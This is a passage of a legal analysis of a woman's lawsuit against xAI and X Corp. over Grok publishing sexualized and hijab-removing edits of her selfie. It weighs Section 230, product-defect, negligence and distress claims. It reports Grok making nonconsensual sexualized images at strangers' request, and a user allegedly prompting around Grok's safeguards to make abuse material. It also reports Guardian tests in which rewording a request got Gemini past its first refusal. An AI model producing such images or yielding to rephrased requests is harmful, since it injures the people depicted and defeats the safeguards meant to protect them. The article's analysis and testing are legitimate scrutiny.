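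## Who made the images: the user, Grok or the company

Whichever court hears the case, the companies will probably argue that they only supplied a tool and that X users were responsible for the pictures. This argument matters because Section 230 shields online services from liability for other people's content but not for their own.

Al-Khatahtbeh's lawyers try to answer in advance the argument that the user made the images. According to Bot Mutiny, they write in the complaint, "A user prompt is a request for material; it is not the material itself." They say the defendants generated the pictures and then posted them from the Grok account.

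The quoted sentence is true, since someone who reads the words "put her in a bikini" has not seen a picture of her in one. But it doesn't show that the users had no part in making the pictures. A man who pays someone to forge a signature also only makes a request, but he shares responsibility for the forgery.

Grok made the pictures in the everyday sense that a printer makes a page, but it is software, so nobody can sue it or collect money from it. According to the technology site Techdirt, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held in August 2026 that a person, not an AI agent, does the "accessing" under federal hacking law. That ruling concerned a different law, but courts would very likely treat Grok the same way. Responsibility therefore lies with the users, the companies or both.

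### xAI's position

Musk wrote in a post on X on January 14, 2026, that Grok never makes pictures unprompted, "only according to user requests" (quoted in Datta, 2026, *Wyoming Woman Joins Lawsuit Against Elon Musk's xAI*). He was denying that he knew of any naked pictures of minors made with Grok, but the point applies to adults too. The company makes a similar argument in its defense against Jess Asato in London.

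In the same post, Musk said that Grok would refuse to produce anything illegal. This weakens his point about requests, because if xAI can make Grok refuse some of them, what Grok produces depends on xAI's decisions as well as on what users type.

In July xAI sued a Grok user, Terry Harwood, a South Carolina man whom police had arrested on charges of sexually exploiting minors. The suit is apparently the first that an AI company has brought against a user over its own system's output (Stanciuc, 2026, *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*). xAI alleges that Harwood wrote prompts to get around Grok's safeguards and generate child sexual abuse material. The suit also concerns sexualized images of adults (Moon, 2026, *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*).

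xAI relies on its terms of service, which Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026) quotes. They forbid "undressing or nudifying real persons", wording that treats the user as the one who does the undressing. xAI also relies on an indemnification clause, under which users promise to cover the company's losses if other people sue it over what they did.

The indemnification claim doesn't fit well with the idea that users alone are responsible, because xAI would mainly need the money if it had to pay victims. The claim is not an admission of liability, since xAI could also use such a clause to recover its legal costs. But the clause only allocates the cost between xAI and the user, and cannot reduce what either owes the person in the picture, who never agreed to it.

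In the Techdirt article, Mike Masnick objects that xAI is suing a man for using the tool in a way xAI had enabled, after Musk himself had joined in the bikini trend. xAI would presumably point to the safeguards that Harwood allegedly defeated. It could not give that answer for most of the edits on X in early January, when simple requests were enough, according to AI Forensics.

### What Section 230 protects

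Congress passed Section 230 so that online services could host and moderate what people post without being liable for all of it. In *Barnes v. Yahoo!* (2009), the Ninth Circuit set out three conditions for protection:

1. The defendant provides or uses an interactive computer service, such as a website.
2. The plaintiff's claim treats the defendant as the publisher or speaker of some information.
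3. That information came from another "information content provider".

xAI and X Corp. both run online services, and a claim over posting pictures or leaving them up treats them as publishers. (Al-Khatahtbeh's product claims may avoid this, because they are about how xAI designed Grok.) The main dispute will be whether the pictures came from somebody else.

The statute defines an information content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information (quoted in *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says*, Tushnet's blog, 2026). The words "in part" help Al-Khatahtbeh a great deal because she does not have to show that the users contributed nothing. A picture can have two providers, and a company that is one of them loses its protection.

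Read literally, though, "in part" would leave hardly any website protected, since even a blank comment box helps a little with what people write in it. The Ninth Circuit dealt with this problem in *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008). The roommate-matching site required users to state their sex, sexual orientation and whether they had children. Under the court's test, a site is partly responsible for what its users post when it "contributes materially" to whatever makes the post illegal. Roommates.com was therefore responsible for its own questions and for filtering listings by the answers, but not for what people wrote in an open comment box, although some of that was discriminatory too.

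The court gave an example fairly close to photo editing. A website that corrects the spelling in a user's message keeps its protection, but one that deletes the word "not" from a message saying that someone did not steal an artwork is liable for the resulting libel. By the same reasoning, a site would keep its protection if it cropped a woman's selfie but lose it if it edited out her clothes. However, the website in the court's example acts on its own initiative, while Grok was answering a stranger's request, so xAI would argue that the stranger was responsible for the harmful change.

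### From a word processor to an image model

Comparing Grok with other ways of producing text or pictures helps show how much the user's request should count in deciding who made the images. Someone who writes a libelous letter in a word processor chooses every word, and the company that made the software adds nothing to the libel.

A photo editor with a removal brush does more, because the software fills the gap after the user paints over a scarf. An older brush copies nearby pixels and would probably leave a smear of coat or background. A newer one can generate convincing hair, so the software now supplies some of what the woman objects to. The user still selects the area, looks at the result and decides whether to publish it. If the software runs on the user's own computer, the company may never have the picture.

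A search engine finds pages that other people wrote. In *Roommates.com* the court said that a search engine is a neutral tool, so it does not contribute to discrimination when somebody uses it to look for a "white roommate". The legal position changes if the search engine writes its own answer. In 2026 a regional court in Munich temporarily barred Google from repeating false claims that tied two publishers to scams. The claims had appeared in AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's search results. Techdirt reports that the court treated these summaries as Google's own content, unlike a list of results. The German ruling has no authority in California, but the difference between finding a statement and writing one is the same there.

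Suppose instead that a customer sends a human artist a photograph and asks for a painting of the woman without her hijab. The artist invents the hair. The customer shares the responsibility, but few people would accept "I only paint on request" as a complete defense, because the artist could have refused. Unlike Grok, the artist understood what she was doing and can be blamed for it, but she would have supplied the hair even if she couldn't be blamed. If she worked for a studio that took commissions from the public, the studio would ordinarily be responsible for her work. If Grok takes the artist's place, xAI is roughly in the position of the studio.

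An image model like Grok's supplies nearly everything except the idea and the original photograph. The user writes a few words and controls nothing after that. Three Tennessee teenagers who are suing xAI over sexual images of them as minors use this argument in their complaint. They call the finished picture "the model's own creation" and point out that it could not have existed without the model. It also could not have existed without the prompt, so it is more useful to compare what each side contributed. The user chose the woman and what to do to her, and Grok made up the hair or the body and made it look real.

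This series has no sharp dividing line. A removal brush, for example, becomes an image model as the software improves. But Grok's public replies are at the far end in two respects. The software generates most of what is objectionable, and the user doesn't see the picture before Grok posts it.

### What courts have said about AI output

No known court ruling decides whether Section 230 protects a company whose image model makes a sexualized picture at a user's request. In a nonbinding remark at a 2023 Supreme Court hearing, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that the law would not cover poetry or polemics written by AI.

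The closest ruling is *Bouck v. Meta Platforms*, which Judge Richard Seeborg issued on March 24, 2026, in the same federal district where Al-Khatahtbeh later sued. The plaintiffs had lost money in a penny-stock scam after clicking Facebook and Instagram ads in which well-known business figures seemed to offer stock tips. They alleged that the scammers had used Meta's advertising tools, one of which generates text and images with AI. Meta replied that its tools were neutral and that the scammers had provided the offending content.

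Seeborg rejected this defense at that early stage. In his view, Section 230 protects a service that organizes what users provide, but not one that creates the information itself. He relied on a test by a Reuters journalist, who asked Meta's tool for an ad about making 10 percent a week. According to Tushnet's blog, some of the ads repeated the request, and others added lines like "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" and promised steady income from a "proven system". Seeborg wrote that the scammers may have inspired this language, but it was "still the creation of Meta".

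On the same day, he dismissed a companion case, *Suddeth v. Meta Platforms*, in which the plaintiffs complained that Meta's algorithms had spread scam ads. Section 230 applied there because the scammers had made the ads by themselves. Eric Goldman discusses both rulings in *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026). He says one way to read *Bouck* is that Section 230 doesn't cover anything new that a model produces, as opposed to material it repeats word for word. On that reading, it wouldn't cover the hair and body that Grok made up for Al-Khatahtbeh.

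xAI's best reply is that Meta's tool added claims nobody had asked for. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, of the law firm Katten, emphasize this feature of the ruling. Grok's users, by contrast, asked for exactly what Al-Khatahtbeh objects to. The three lawyers also argue that a generative tool ought to count as neutral, because it works the same way whether or not the user has a lawful purpose. Grok would presumably follow the same steps for a man who wants to see himself in a bikini. What makes the edit wrongful is that this particular woman did not agree to it, and the user picked her.

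This argument is serious but leaves out part of what makes the picture unlawful. Section 1708.86 requires a sexually explicit picture as well as a lack of consent, and a prompt contains no realistic nude body. If Grok produced one, it supplied the explicit content that the statute requires. In this respect Al-Khatahtbeh's case is stronger than *Bouck*, where a scammer who asked for an ad promising huge returns had already supplied most of the lie.

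The argument works better for xAI on the racial slur, because the user presumably supplied the word and Grok only drew it on Al-Khatahtbeh's forehead. She could say that a slur in what looks like a photograph of her is worse than the word alone, but the user contributed much more to the offensiveness of that picture than to that of the others.

*Bouck* could also help her prove what the companies knew. Meta had said that software, not people, reviewed its ads. Seeborg called this answer "confounding", because Meta had chosen to use the software and could not then claim ignorance. A judge who agreed might find that xAI knew what users were asking for, even if no employee read the prompts. Tushnet objects on her blog that Meta really had no specific knowledge of the ads, and Goldman finds Seeborg's treatment of the question superficial. Another judge could easily side with them.

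No other judge has to follow *Bouck*, and Seeborg was assuming that the plaintiffs' allegations were true. He dismissed the whole case on June 11 because the plaintiffs, by arguing that Meta had made the false statements, had turned their suit into one about securities fraud, and federal law bars that kind of suit under state law. Another judge dismissed two similar cases on the same ground in July. If the plaintiffs appeal, the Ninth Circuit will probably focus on securities law and may never reach the question about AI.

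Goldman describes this as a familiar pattern in which the argument that overcomes Section 230 then defeats the claim. Al-Khatahtbeh has no securities problem, but if she persuades a court that the pictures are the companies' own content, the companies may claim a free speech right in them. xAI is already suing over a Minnesota law against nudification, arguing that it punishes AI platforms for "assisting in the creation" of protected speech (MPR News, 2026). That wording could weaken a Section 230 defense, in which xAI may need to say it was not responsible even "in part" for creating a picture.

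Minnesota's lawyers have the opposite difficulty because they argue, in their *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), that any free speech interest belongs to Grok's users and not to xAI. That is close to what xAI might like to say about authorship in California. Jeff Kosseff, a legal scholar who wrote a history of Section 230, told MPR News that it is still unsettled whether such rights belong to the company, the person who writes the prompt or the person who receives the output.

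The Tennessee teenagers' suit may produce the first ruling on Grok's pictures. They filed it as a class action in San José on March 16, 2026. The next day, Miller (2026) reported in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits* that the suit could test the reach of Section 230. In July, their lawyers amended the complaint to add two plaintiffs and another AI company, Stability AI. One new plaintiff says her stepfather used Grok to make roughly 7,000 sexually explicit images from a photograph of her at age 11, according to her lawyers at Lieff Cabraser.

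No ruling on Section 230 in that case seems to have been reported by late November. A future ruling may not settle much for Al-Khatahtbeh, because the teenagers have a claim under federal trafficking law, and Congress exempted some trafficking claims from Section 230 in 2018. They also accuse xAI of producing child sexual abuse material, a federal crime. To decide that claim, the judge may have to say whether xAI or the user "produced" a picture, and Al-Khatahtbeh's lawyers could quote the answer even though the statute is different.

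### Making, posting and hosting the pictures

Al-Khatahtbeh says the companies made the pictures, posted them and left them up. The answer under Section 230 may differ for each.

Al-Khatahtbeh's strongest argument, at least against xAI, is about who made the images. xAI's model invented the parts she objects to, which looks like a material contribution under *Roommates.com*. The companies' conduct elsewhere could support this argument. The attorneys general who sued in November allege that xAI built Grok's "spicy mode" to produce nudity, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026). A feature built for that purpose would hardly be neutral, but the public replies on X did not necessarily involve spicy mode.

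X Corp. could argue that it did not make the images because the model belongs to xAI. Al-Khatahtbeh's answer is that X Corp. built Grok into its site as its own feature. The "Edit image" button next to every photograph is some evidence of this, but the court would have to decide whether X Corp., by offering the button, contributed to what made the images illegal or only gave users access to another company's tool.

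Whether the companies are liable for posting the pictures depends largely on who made them. Section 230 also protects those who pass on other people's material, so if a court decided that the users alone had created the pictures, the companies could argue that the Grok account only passed them on. In *Batzel v. Smith* (2003), a case about a message in an email newsletter, the Ninth Circuit limited this protection to material that its creator had supplied and that appeared to be meant for publication online. A user who tags Grok in a public reply surely expects a public answer, but the user never had the altered picture and so could not have supplied it.

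If a user instead made a picture privately in Grok's app, looked at it and then uploaded it to X, the user would clearly have posted it. xAI would be answerable, if at all, only for making the picture and giving it to the user.

The companies' best defense concerns hosting, since Section 230 most clearly protects a website that leaves up what other people have posted. In 2025 Judge John Mendez ruled for X on a California law that required platforms to remove certain election deepfakes within 72 hours of a report. He reasoned that platforms "don't have anything to do with these videos", according to the Washington Examiner's *Court sides with Musk, X on California law restricting election-related AI deepfakes*. X Corp. could make that argument about copies that users saved and reposted, but it would struggle to do so about pictures from Grok's account if Al-Khatahtbeh is right about how closely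 it worked with xAI.

X Corp. could also argue that if xAI made the pictures, they came from "another" content provider, because the two companies are related but legally separate. Section 230 might then protect X Corp. To defeat this argument, Al-Khatahtbeh would again have to show that X Corp. helped to develop the pictures.

*Barnes* shows that Al-Khatahtbeh risks losing her fifth claim, negligent undertaking. In that case, a man had posted fake Yahoo profiles of his former girlfriend, with nude photographs, and a Yahoo employee promised her that the company would deal with them. When it didn't, she sued for negligent undertaking. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 barred the claim because publishers decide whether to remove content. The court let the woman try to enforce the promise itself, but Al-Khatahtbeh makes no such claim. Using AI to make removal decisions doesn't seem to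 change this. In 2024 a federal judge in California held that Section 230 protected X's use of AI to moderate content, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Content Moderation Protected by Platform Shield, Judge Says* (2024).

Section 1708.86's provision on helping others may also be less useful to Al-Khatahtbeh than it looks. If the users were the only creators, Section 230 would probably bar a claim that the companies had aided them. She therefore needs the court to find that at least one company was partly responsible for making the pictures.

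If a judge in California rejected the Section 230 defense at the start, the companies could not appeal immediately. The Ninth Circuit ruled in *California v. Meta* in August 2026 that such appeals have to wait. Cope (2026), a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, explains the ruling in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* and criticizes it because it will make small websites pay for long lawsuits that they should win. Al-Khatahtbeh could then start requesting xAI's internal messages, though the companies could still raise the defense in a later appeal. If the case moved to Texas, the judge would be bound by the Fifth Circuit's decisions, not by this ruling or *Roommates.com*.

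## Whether Grok was a defective product

Al-Khatahtbeh's second claim challenges how the companies designed Grok. The removal of her hijab may matter most under this claim. Section 1708.86 covers only nudity and sexual acts, but product liability law is not limited to the exposure of particular body parts, so her lawyers could treat the removal itself as a harm. The claim may also avoid Section 230 immunity.

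The claim relies on strict liability, under which a company can be liable for a defective product even if it was not careless. The California Supreme Court adopted this rule in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), after a piece of wood flew out of a home power tool and hit a man in the forehead. The court wanted manufacturers to pay for such injuries because the injured people usually cannot protect themselves. According to the Minnesota Attorney General, xAI's owner, SpaceX, has set aside over half a billion dollars for possible losses from Grok lawsuits and other claims.

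### California's two tests

A California plaintiff can prove a design defect in either of two ways, which the court set out in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a case about a construction loader:

1. Consumer expectation. The product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when somebody used it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way.
2. Risk against benefit. The design caused the plaintiff's injury, and the manufacturer cannot prove that the benefits of the design outweigh its risks.

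A defect claim can rest on foreseeable misuse, so xAI cannot win just by pointing out that its terms forbade using Grok to undress people in images. Users had been doing so publicly for months, which made the misuse foreseeable.

The consumer expectation test works best for simple failures. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), a driver broke her ankles when a wheel came loose in a collision and crushed the floor of her car. The court limited the test to products whose minimum safety people can judge from everyday experience. Drivers know that a car shouldn't explode at a stoplight, but not how its frame should behave in a particular crash. In crash cases like Soule's, the jury has to weigh the design's risks and benefits.

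The outcome for Grok depends largely on who counts as the ordinary consumer. A user who asked for a picture of a woman without her hijab got what he expected. But people who post photographs are also consumers of X, and most of them would not expect its chatbot to publish pictures of them in lingerie. That expectation requires no technical knowledge, which helps the plaintiff under *Soule*.

It is less clear what users would expect about a scarf. Photo apps have changed people's hair and clothes for years, and a typical user may never have considered whether an app should leave a hijab alone. Women who wear one probably have, but X is for the general public, so their expectations may not decide whether Grok was defective.

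xAI could also argue that by January Grok was notorious for undressing women, so nobody could have expected it to be safe. Taken seriously, this argument would reward a company for its bad reputation. The court in *Barker* did not want consumers' expectations to be the only test, partly because people often don't know how safe a product could be.

Al-Khatahtbeh would do better with the risk-benefit test, mainly because it shifts the burden of proof. Once she shows that the design was a cause of her harm, the companies have to justify it. The jury considers how serious and how likely the danger was, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost and what users would have lost. Only the benefits of the design she is challenging count, so xAI has to do more than show that people find image editing useful. It has to defend editing strangers' photographs without checking for consent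 and posting the results before anyone has looked at them.

That would be difficult for the lingerie and bikini pictures. Grok posted such pictures so often in early January that the danger was hardly remote. Prompt filters and output classifiers already existed, and using them would mostly have blocked some jokes and some legitimate swimwear pictures.

xAI's own restrictions in mid-January look like proof that a safer design was possible, but Al-Khatahtbeh may not be able to use them. Federal courts do not admit later safety improvements as evidence that an earlier design was defective, since companies might otherwise be reluctant to make any. She could use the restrictions to show feasibility only if the companies disputed it, so they might concede the point to keep the evidence out.

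The restrictions are also weaker than they sound. Newsday reported that X promised to block edits showing real people in revealing clothing only where such pictures are illegal. Baldocchi notes in *Defective by Design?* that the Associated Press could still make nonconsensual images with a free account in California after xAI announced its changes. Either filtering these images is harder than it looks, or the company didn't do it thoroughly.

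A filter for hijab removal is harder to design. It would have to tell a hijab from a winter scarf, and it would sometimes refuse a request from the wearer herself. A simpler option was for Grok to refuse to alter the people in a photograph unless the account that posted it had agreed. This rule requires no judgment about religion or nudity, and it would have stopped every edit of the selfie that strangers requested under her post. It would also have stopped harmless jokes and most of the feature's use on X. The companies would object to losing so much, but Al-Khatahtbeh could reply that they could have let people opt in.

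### The Guardian's tests of four chatbots

Competing products can show whether a safer design is practical. On October 1, 2026, the Guardian published tests of ChatGPT, Grok, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. Its reporter Johana Bhuiyan asked them to remove the hijab from an AI-generated picture of a woman, according to SmarterArticles' *Unveiled by a Prompt* (2026). The newspaper tried similar requests with a Sikh man's turban, a Catholic nun's habit and a woman's dress.

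The tests followed a post on X by Julien Odoul, a French member of parliament from the far-right National Rally. The post included a picture of a real Muslim woman crossing a street, altered to remove her hijab and long-sleeved dress. Young (2026), in *ChatGPT and Grok remove hijabs from images in Guardian chatbot tests*, says it was unclear what software was used or whether Odoul had altered the picture himself.

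The fullest account of the results is Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini Removed a Hijab in Guardian Tests* (2026).

| Chatbot | Hijab | Turban | Nun's habit | Dress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Removed | Removed | Removed | Refused |
| Grok | Removed | Not reported | Not reported | Refused, but offered a "less explicit version" |
| Gemini | Refused, then removed when asked to make the woman look more "western" | Refused, then removed after a similar request | Removed | Not reported |
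| Claude | Cannot edit images, and said it would not make this edit anyway | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

ChatGPT wrote that taking off a hijab "changes a head covering", whereas taking off a dress would expose the woman's body. But it later wrote that showing the hair of a woman who wears a hijab "can be a meaningful violation of privacy or religious practice".

Grok called the hijab edit "a relatively straightforward clothing/hair change". It would not remove the dress but offered to swap it for underwear or another outfit, or to do a "partial reveal".

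Gemini at first said that it could not alter someone's appearance without consent, and that removing a head covering would mean guessing what was underneath. Both reasons also apply to the nun's habit, which Gemini removed. Claude's answer, which was about a real woman, said the edit would change how she appeared "in a way tied to their religious dress and identity" and that someone could use it to harass or misrepresent her.

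These explanations are weak evidence of how the companies designed their products. A chatbot can produce a plausible reason for almost anything it has done, and ChatGPT's explanation changed during the conversation. OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic declined to comment.

The Guardian's results also call for some caution, because it ran only a few trials and chatbots can respond differently to the same request. One refusal doesn't show that a chatbot would usually refuse. Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Strip Muslim Women's Hijabs When Asked* (2026) emphasizes that nobody in the pictures was real. A chatbot might be stricter with a photograph of a real woman, or it might be unable to tell the difference, since Gemini's first refusal mentioned "photos of real people". The tests also came nine months after Grok edited Al-Khatahtbeh's selfie, and any of the models could have changed in that time.

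ChatGPT and Grok both refused to remove a dress, which supports Al-Khatahtbeh's argument that a company can build an image editor that refuses to undress people. Grok's offer of underwear would also help her case, because putting women in underwear is much of what people objected to in January. xAI could respond that Grok only offered to make that edit, and that the woman in the image did not exist.

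The tests help xAI on the hijab. If ChatGPT and Gemini also remove a headscarf, the company can say that Grok is no worse than its leading competitors in this respect. Gemini's first answer suggests that a rule against removing head coverings is possible, but one rewording of the request got around it. Eviane Leidig, whose research group studies organized hate, told the Guardian that removing a hijab may not clearly break platform rules "but it's still harmful". If she is right, the whole industry has the same gap in its rules.

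### Whether xAI skipped standard safeguards

Al-Khatahtbeh alleges that xAI skipped industry-standard safeguards, including filters, red-teaming and a 48-hour removal process, according to Bot Mutiny's *Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026). There is no single official standard, so "industry standard" has to mean what other developers commonly did before January 2026.

Filtering and red-teaming were established by then. In 2022 OpenAI said that it had filtered sexual pictures out of the training data for its image model DALL-E 2 and had invited outsiders to probe the model. ChatGPT's refusals in Bloomberg's January 2026 test also suggest that such protections were in use. OpenAI's example shows that a company could offer a popular image generator with these protections, though one competitor's practice does not establish a standard.

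The 48-hour removal process is a weaker example. Federal law did not yet require one, and other developers' image generators mostly returned pictures to the user without posting them on a social network, so those developers had less to remove. No reported part of the list covers religious clothing, so even if xAI had followed all of it, Grok might still have produced a picture of Al-Khatahtbeh fully dressed but without her scarf.

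xAI might still be liable even if it proved that every other company's product had the same gap. In *Kim v. Toyota* (2018), a driver sued over a pickup truck that didn't have electronic stability control as standard equipment. Toyota pointed out that no other maker's pickups did either. The California Supreme Court held that a manufacturer can't use industry custom to show that it behaved reasonably, because strict liability doesn't depend on whether it did. But a jury may consider custom as evidence of how much a safer design would cost or how it would make the product worse. xAI could therefore use the Guardian's results to argue that hijab filters are hard to build, but not that removing hijabs is acceptable because ChatGPT does it.

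Custom matters more to the negligence claims, which concern the companies' behavior, but it isn't decisive there either. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for going to sea without working radios, even though few tugs carried them. The court reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

### Whether software can be a product

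Strict liability applies to products, which are traditionally physical objects sold to people. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after relying on a mushroom guide, and the Ninth Circuit held that the ideas in a book are not a product. The court mentioned that software might be one if it "fails to yield the result for which it was designed". That remark makes Al-Khatahtbeh's case harder, because Grok produced what users had asked for. She has to argue that xAI should have designed Grok to block such requests.

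Judges in California have since disagreed about how product liability law applies to software. In October 2023 Carolyn Kuhl, a state judge in Los Angeles, dismissed product liability claims over social media's effects on children but let negligence claims continue. A month later Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, a federal judge in the district where Al-Khatahtbeh sued, considered each challenged feature, such as parental controls, separately and asked whether it resembled something in a physical product.

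On that approach, Al-Khatahtbeh should focus on safeguards, such as a filter or a check for the poster's consent, rather than on the pictures themselves. Those safeguards are somewhat like a lock or a guard on a saw, whereas a picture of a woman in lingerie is more like the contents of the mushroom guide.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* is the best-known ruling on a chatbot. Megan Garcia sued in Florida after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to a character on the Character.AI app, killed himself in February 2024. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of her claims go forward. Conway treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about ideas expressed in it. She also reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged defects.

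Al-Khatahtbeh could make the same argument about pictures that a filter would have blocked. But Conway applied Florida law at an early stage of the case, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury or appeals court tested her view. Another objection is that Grok's pictures are speech, and that the law should not treat speech as a product. This objection raises constitutional questions.

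X Corp. could add that it did not design Grok, but California courts have extended strict liability to companies that help bring another company's product to consumers. In *Bolger v. Amazon* (2020), an appeals court applied it to Amazon over an exploding laptop battery that another company had sold on Amazon's site. If Grok is a product, X Corp.'s role in distributing it could be enough to make X Corp. strictly liable.

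### Suing without using Grok, and without a physical injury

xAI may say that Al-Khatahtbeh was never its customer, but California settled this point long ago. In *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), a new car went out of control because of an alleged defect and hit another vehicle. The state supreme court let the people in the other vehicle sue. It said that bystanders deserve more protection than buyers, if anything, because they have no chance to inspect the product or choose a better one. This describes Al-Khatahtbeh well, since she could not opt out of Grok's edits.

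A much bigger problem is that she reportedly alleges distress, not physical injury. In *Molien v. Kaiser Foundation Hospitals* (1980), a hospital wrongly told a woman that she had syphilis, and her marriage broke up. The California Supreme Court let her husband sue for serious emotional distress although he had no physical injury. Distress counts as serious if a reasonable person could not cope with it adequately.

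*Molien* was a negligence case, but at least one appeals court has applied similar reasoning to a defective product. In *Kately v. Wilkinson* (1983), the court let a woman sue the manufacturer of an allegedly defective boat for the distress she suffered when the boat, which she was steering, struck and killed a family friend. That case involved a death, so Al-Khatahtbeh still needs a court to extend strict liability to a product that hurt nobody physically.

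The policy behind *Greenman* supports her, since xAI is better able than she is to prevent these pictures or pay for the harm. But if distress alone were enough for a product liability claim, every chatbot reply that seriously upset somebody could lead to a suit. A judge worried about this might tell her to rely on negligence instead, where courts have already decided when distress is enough.

### Failure to warn

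Al-Khatahtbeh's third claim would help her if a jury thinks Grok's design was acceptable but that people should have been warned about the danger. In *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas* (1991), an asbestos case, the California Supreme Court held that a manufacturer has to warn of risks it knew about or that the best available science would have revealed.

xAI would struggle to say that the risk was unknowable after months of press reports about Grok undressing women. In September 2025 Leidig's group published a study of 1,326 posts with AI-generated images in India. Sexualized pictures of Muslim women got the most engagement, about 6.7 million interactions, Young reports. The study was not about Grok, but anyone who read it before X added the edit button would have known that Muslim women were likely targets.

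Causation is the main difficulty for a failure-to-warn claim. A warning to the users who wrote the prompts would have been pointless, because they wanted the pictures. Al-Khatahtbeh would have to show that a warning to her would have changed what she did. Perhaps she would have kept the selfie off X or made her account private, but she writes for the public and might well have posted it anyway. If the danger was as widely known as her lawyers need it to be, the companies can argue she didn't need a warning.

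### Negligence

Negligence does not require a product, so the fourth claim could survive even if a court decides that Grok is a service. But to win it, Al-Khatahtbeh has to prove that the companies were careless.

The companies will probably argue that they had no duty to protect Al-Khatahtbeh from strangers. In *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021), the California Supreme Court confirmed that a defendant generally has no duty to protect people from harm caused by someone else, unless it has a special relationship with the victim or the person causing the harm. But this rule does not protect a defendant that helped create the risk. Al-Khatahtbeh can argue that the companies contributed to the harm, rather than merely failing to prevent it, because Grok made and posted the pictures.

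Her fifth claim, negligent undertaking, is that the companies took on a protective task by running a reporting system and performed it badly. Section 230 may block this claim. Ashley St. Clair has stronger facts on this point. According to Newsday, she told the court that X first found no violation in the images she reported, then promised not to let anyone use or alter images of her without her consent. Al-Khatahtbeh's reported allegations include no similar promise.

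Her sixth claim, negligent infliction of emotional distress, adds little as a separate wrong. California treats it as a kind of negligence, so she still needs to show that the companies owed her a duty. Under *Potter v. Firestone* (1993), a case about people who feared cancer after toxic waste got into their water, there is no general duty to avoid causing distress through carelessness. The claim mainly makes clear that she wants compensation for distress.

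### Intentional infliction of emotional distress

The seventh claim doesn't depend on a product or a duty of care, and it could lead to punitive damages. California requires outrageous conduct and intent or recklessness. The defendant must also have aimed the conduct at the plaintiff or knowingly acted in her presence. In *Christensen v. Superior Court* (1991), relatives of people whose remains a crematorium had allegedly mishandled could not bring this kind of claim, because the defendants had not aimed their conduct at the relatives.

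That rule is a serious obstacle for Al-Khatahtbeh. The users who wrote the prompts were targeting her, but nobody at xAI had to know that she existed. Her best evidence concerns what happened after she reported the pictures. She alleges that X hid them from her but left them up for everybody else. A jury might find that outrageous if an employee chose to do it, but an automatic setting would be harder to call outrageous. Judge Conway dismissed Garcia's version of this claim.

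St. Clair's allegations fit the requirement better. She says that after she complained, X took away her premium subscription and her ability to earn money from her account, while Grok kept producing degrading images of her. If she can prove that this was retaliation, the conduct was plainly aimed at her.

### How similar claims have fared against xAI

St. Clair used the product theory ten months before Al-Khatahtbeh did. She sued in New York on January 15, 2026, over altered pictures of herself. One was a photograph of her at 14, edited to put her in a bikini, and others showed her as an adult in a bikini with swastikas on it. St. Clair is Jewish, so the swastika pictures combined sexual humiliation with hostility to her group, much as Al-Khatahtbeh says Grok's edits did in her case. St. Clair's lawyer, Carrie Goldberg, called xAI "a not reasonably safe product."

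New York's test is less favorable to plaintiffs than California's. Baldocchi explains that a plaintiff in New York has to show that the design was not reasonably safe and was a substantial factor in her injury, and the jury weighs the design's usefulness against its risks. Under California's risk-benefit test, the manufacturer has to show that the benefits outweigh the risks. Baldocchi thinks St. Clair's claim could succeed, and sees it as a possible way around the protection platforms usually have under Section 230.

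No court seems to have ruled on whether Grok was defective, because the parties have mostly argued about where the case should be heard. On January 20 the New York judge denied St. Clair's request for an immediate order against xAI but told the company to explain why he should not grant one, according to Mealey's *Federal Judge Wants Transfer, Injunction Bids Explained After X.AI's Removal* (2026). He has since ordered her case moved to Texas, where xAI is suing her for breaking its terms. In April she called that suit "jurisdictional bullying," according to Law360's *St. Clair v. X.AI Holdings Corp* (2026). Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On* reports that xAI has asked the Texas court to let its suit continue.

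The move could affect what St. Clair has to prove, as could a Texas court's use of Texas law in Al-Khatahtbeh's case. A Texas statute requires the plaintiff to prove that a safer alternative design existed. The state's supreme court also refused, in *Boyles v. Kerr* (1993), to recognize a general duty to avoid negligently causing emotional distress. A woman had brought that case against a man who secretly recorded them having sex and showed the tape to friends. Al-Khatahtbeh's sixth claim would probably fail under that ruling.

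Virginia and Oregon sued on November 23, 2026, and no ruling in either case was known by the end of the month. Their complaints resemble Al-Khatahtbeh's in substance. According to OPB, Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, alleges that the defendants "stripped out industry-standard safeguards" to attract tens of millions of users to a chatbot that was behind its competitors. This goes further than her reported allegation that xAI did not use such safeguards, because it suggests that someone deliberately removed them. Jones would need internal documents or witnesses to prove that.

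The states are using consumer protection statutes, not product liability law, so they can argue that the companies harmed consumers without first establishing that Grok is a product or that a particular woman's distress is enough to support a claim. A win for either state would not decide Al-Khatahtbeh's claims, but if the states obtain records of who decided to leave out safeguards and why, her lawyers could ask for them too.

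## Free speech and the order she asks for

Al-Khatahtbeh also asks for an injunction that would change how Grok works. Because it would restrict what other people can do with Grok, it is the part of her lawsuit most open to a free speech objection.

### What the injunction would require

According to Bot Mutiny, the companies would have to:

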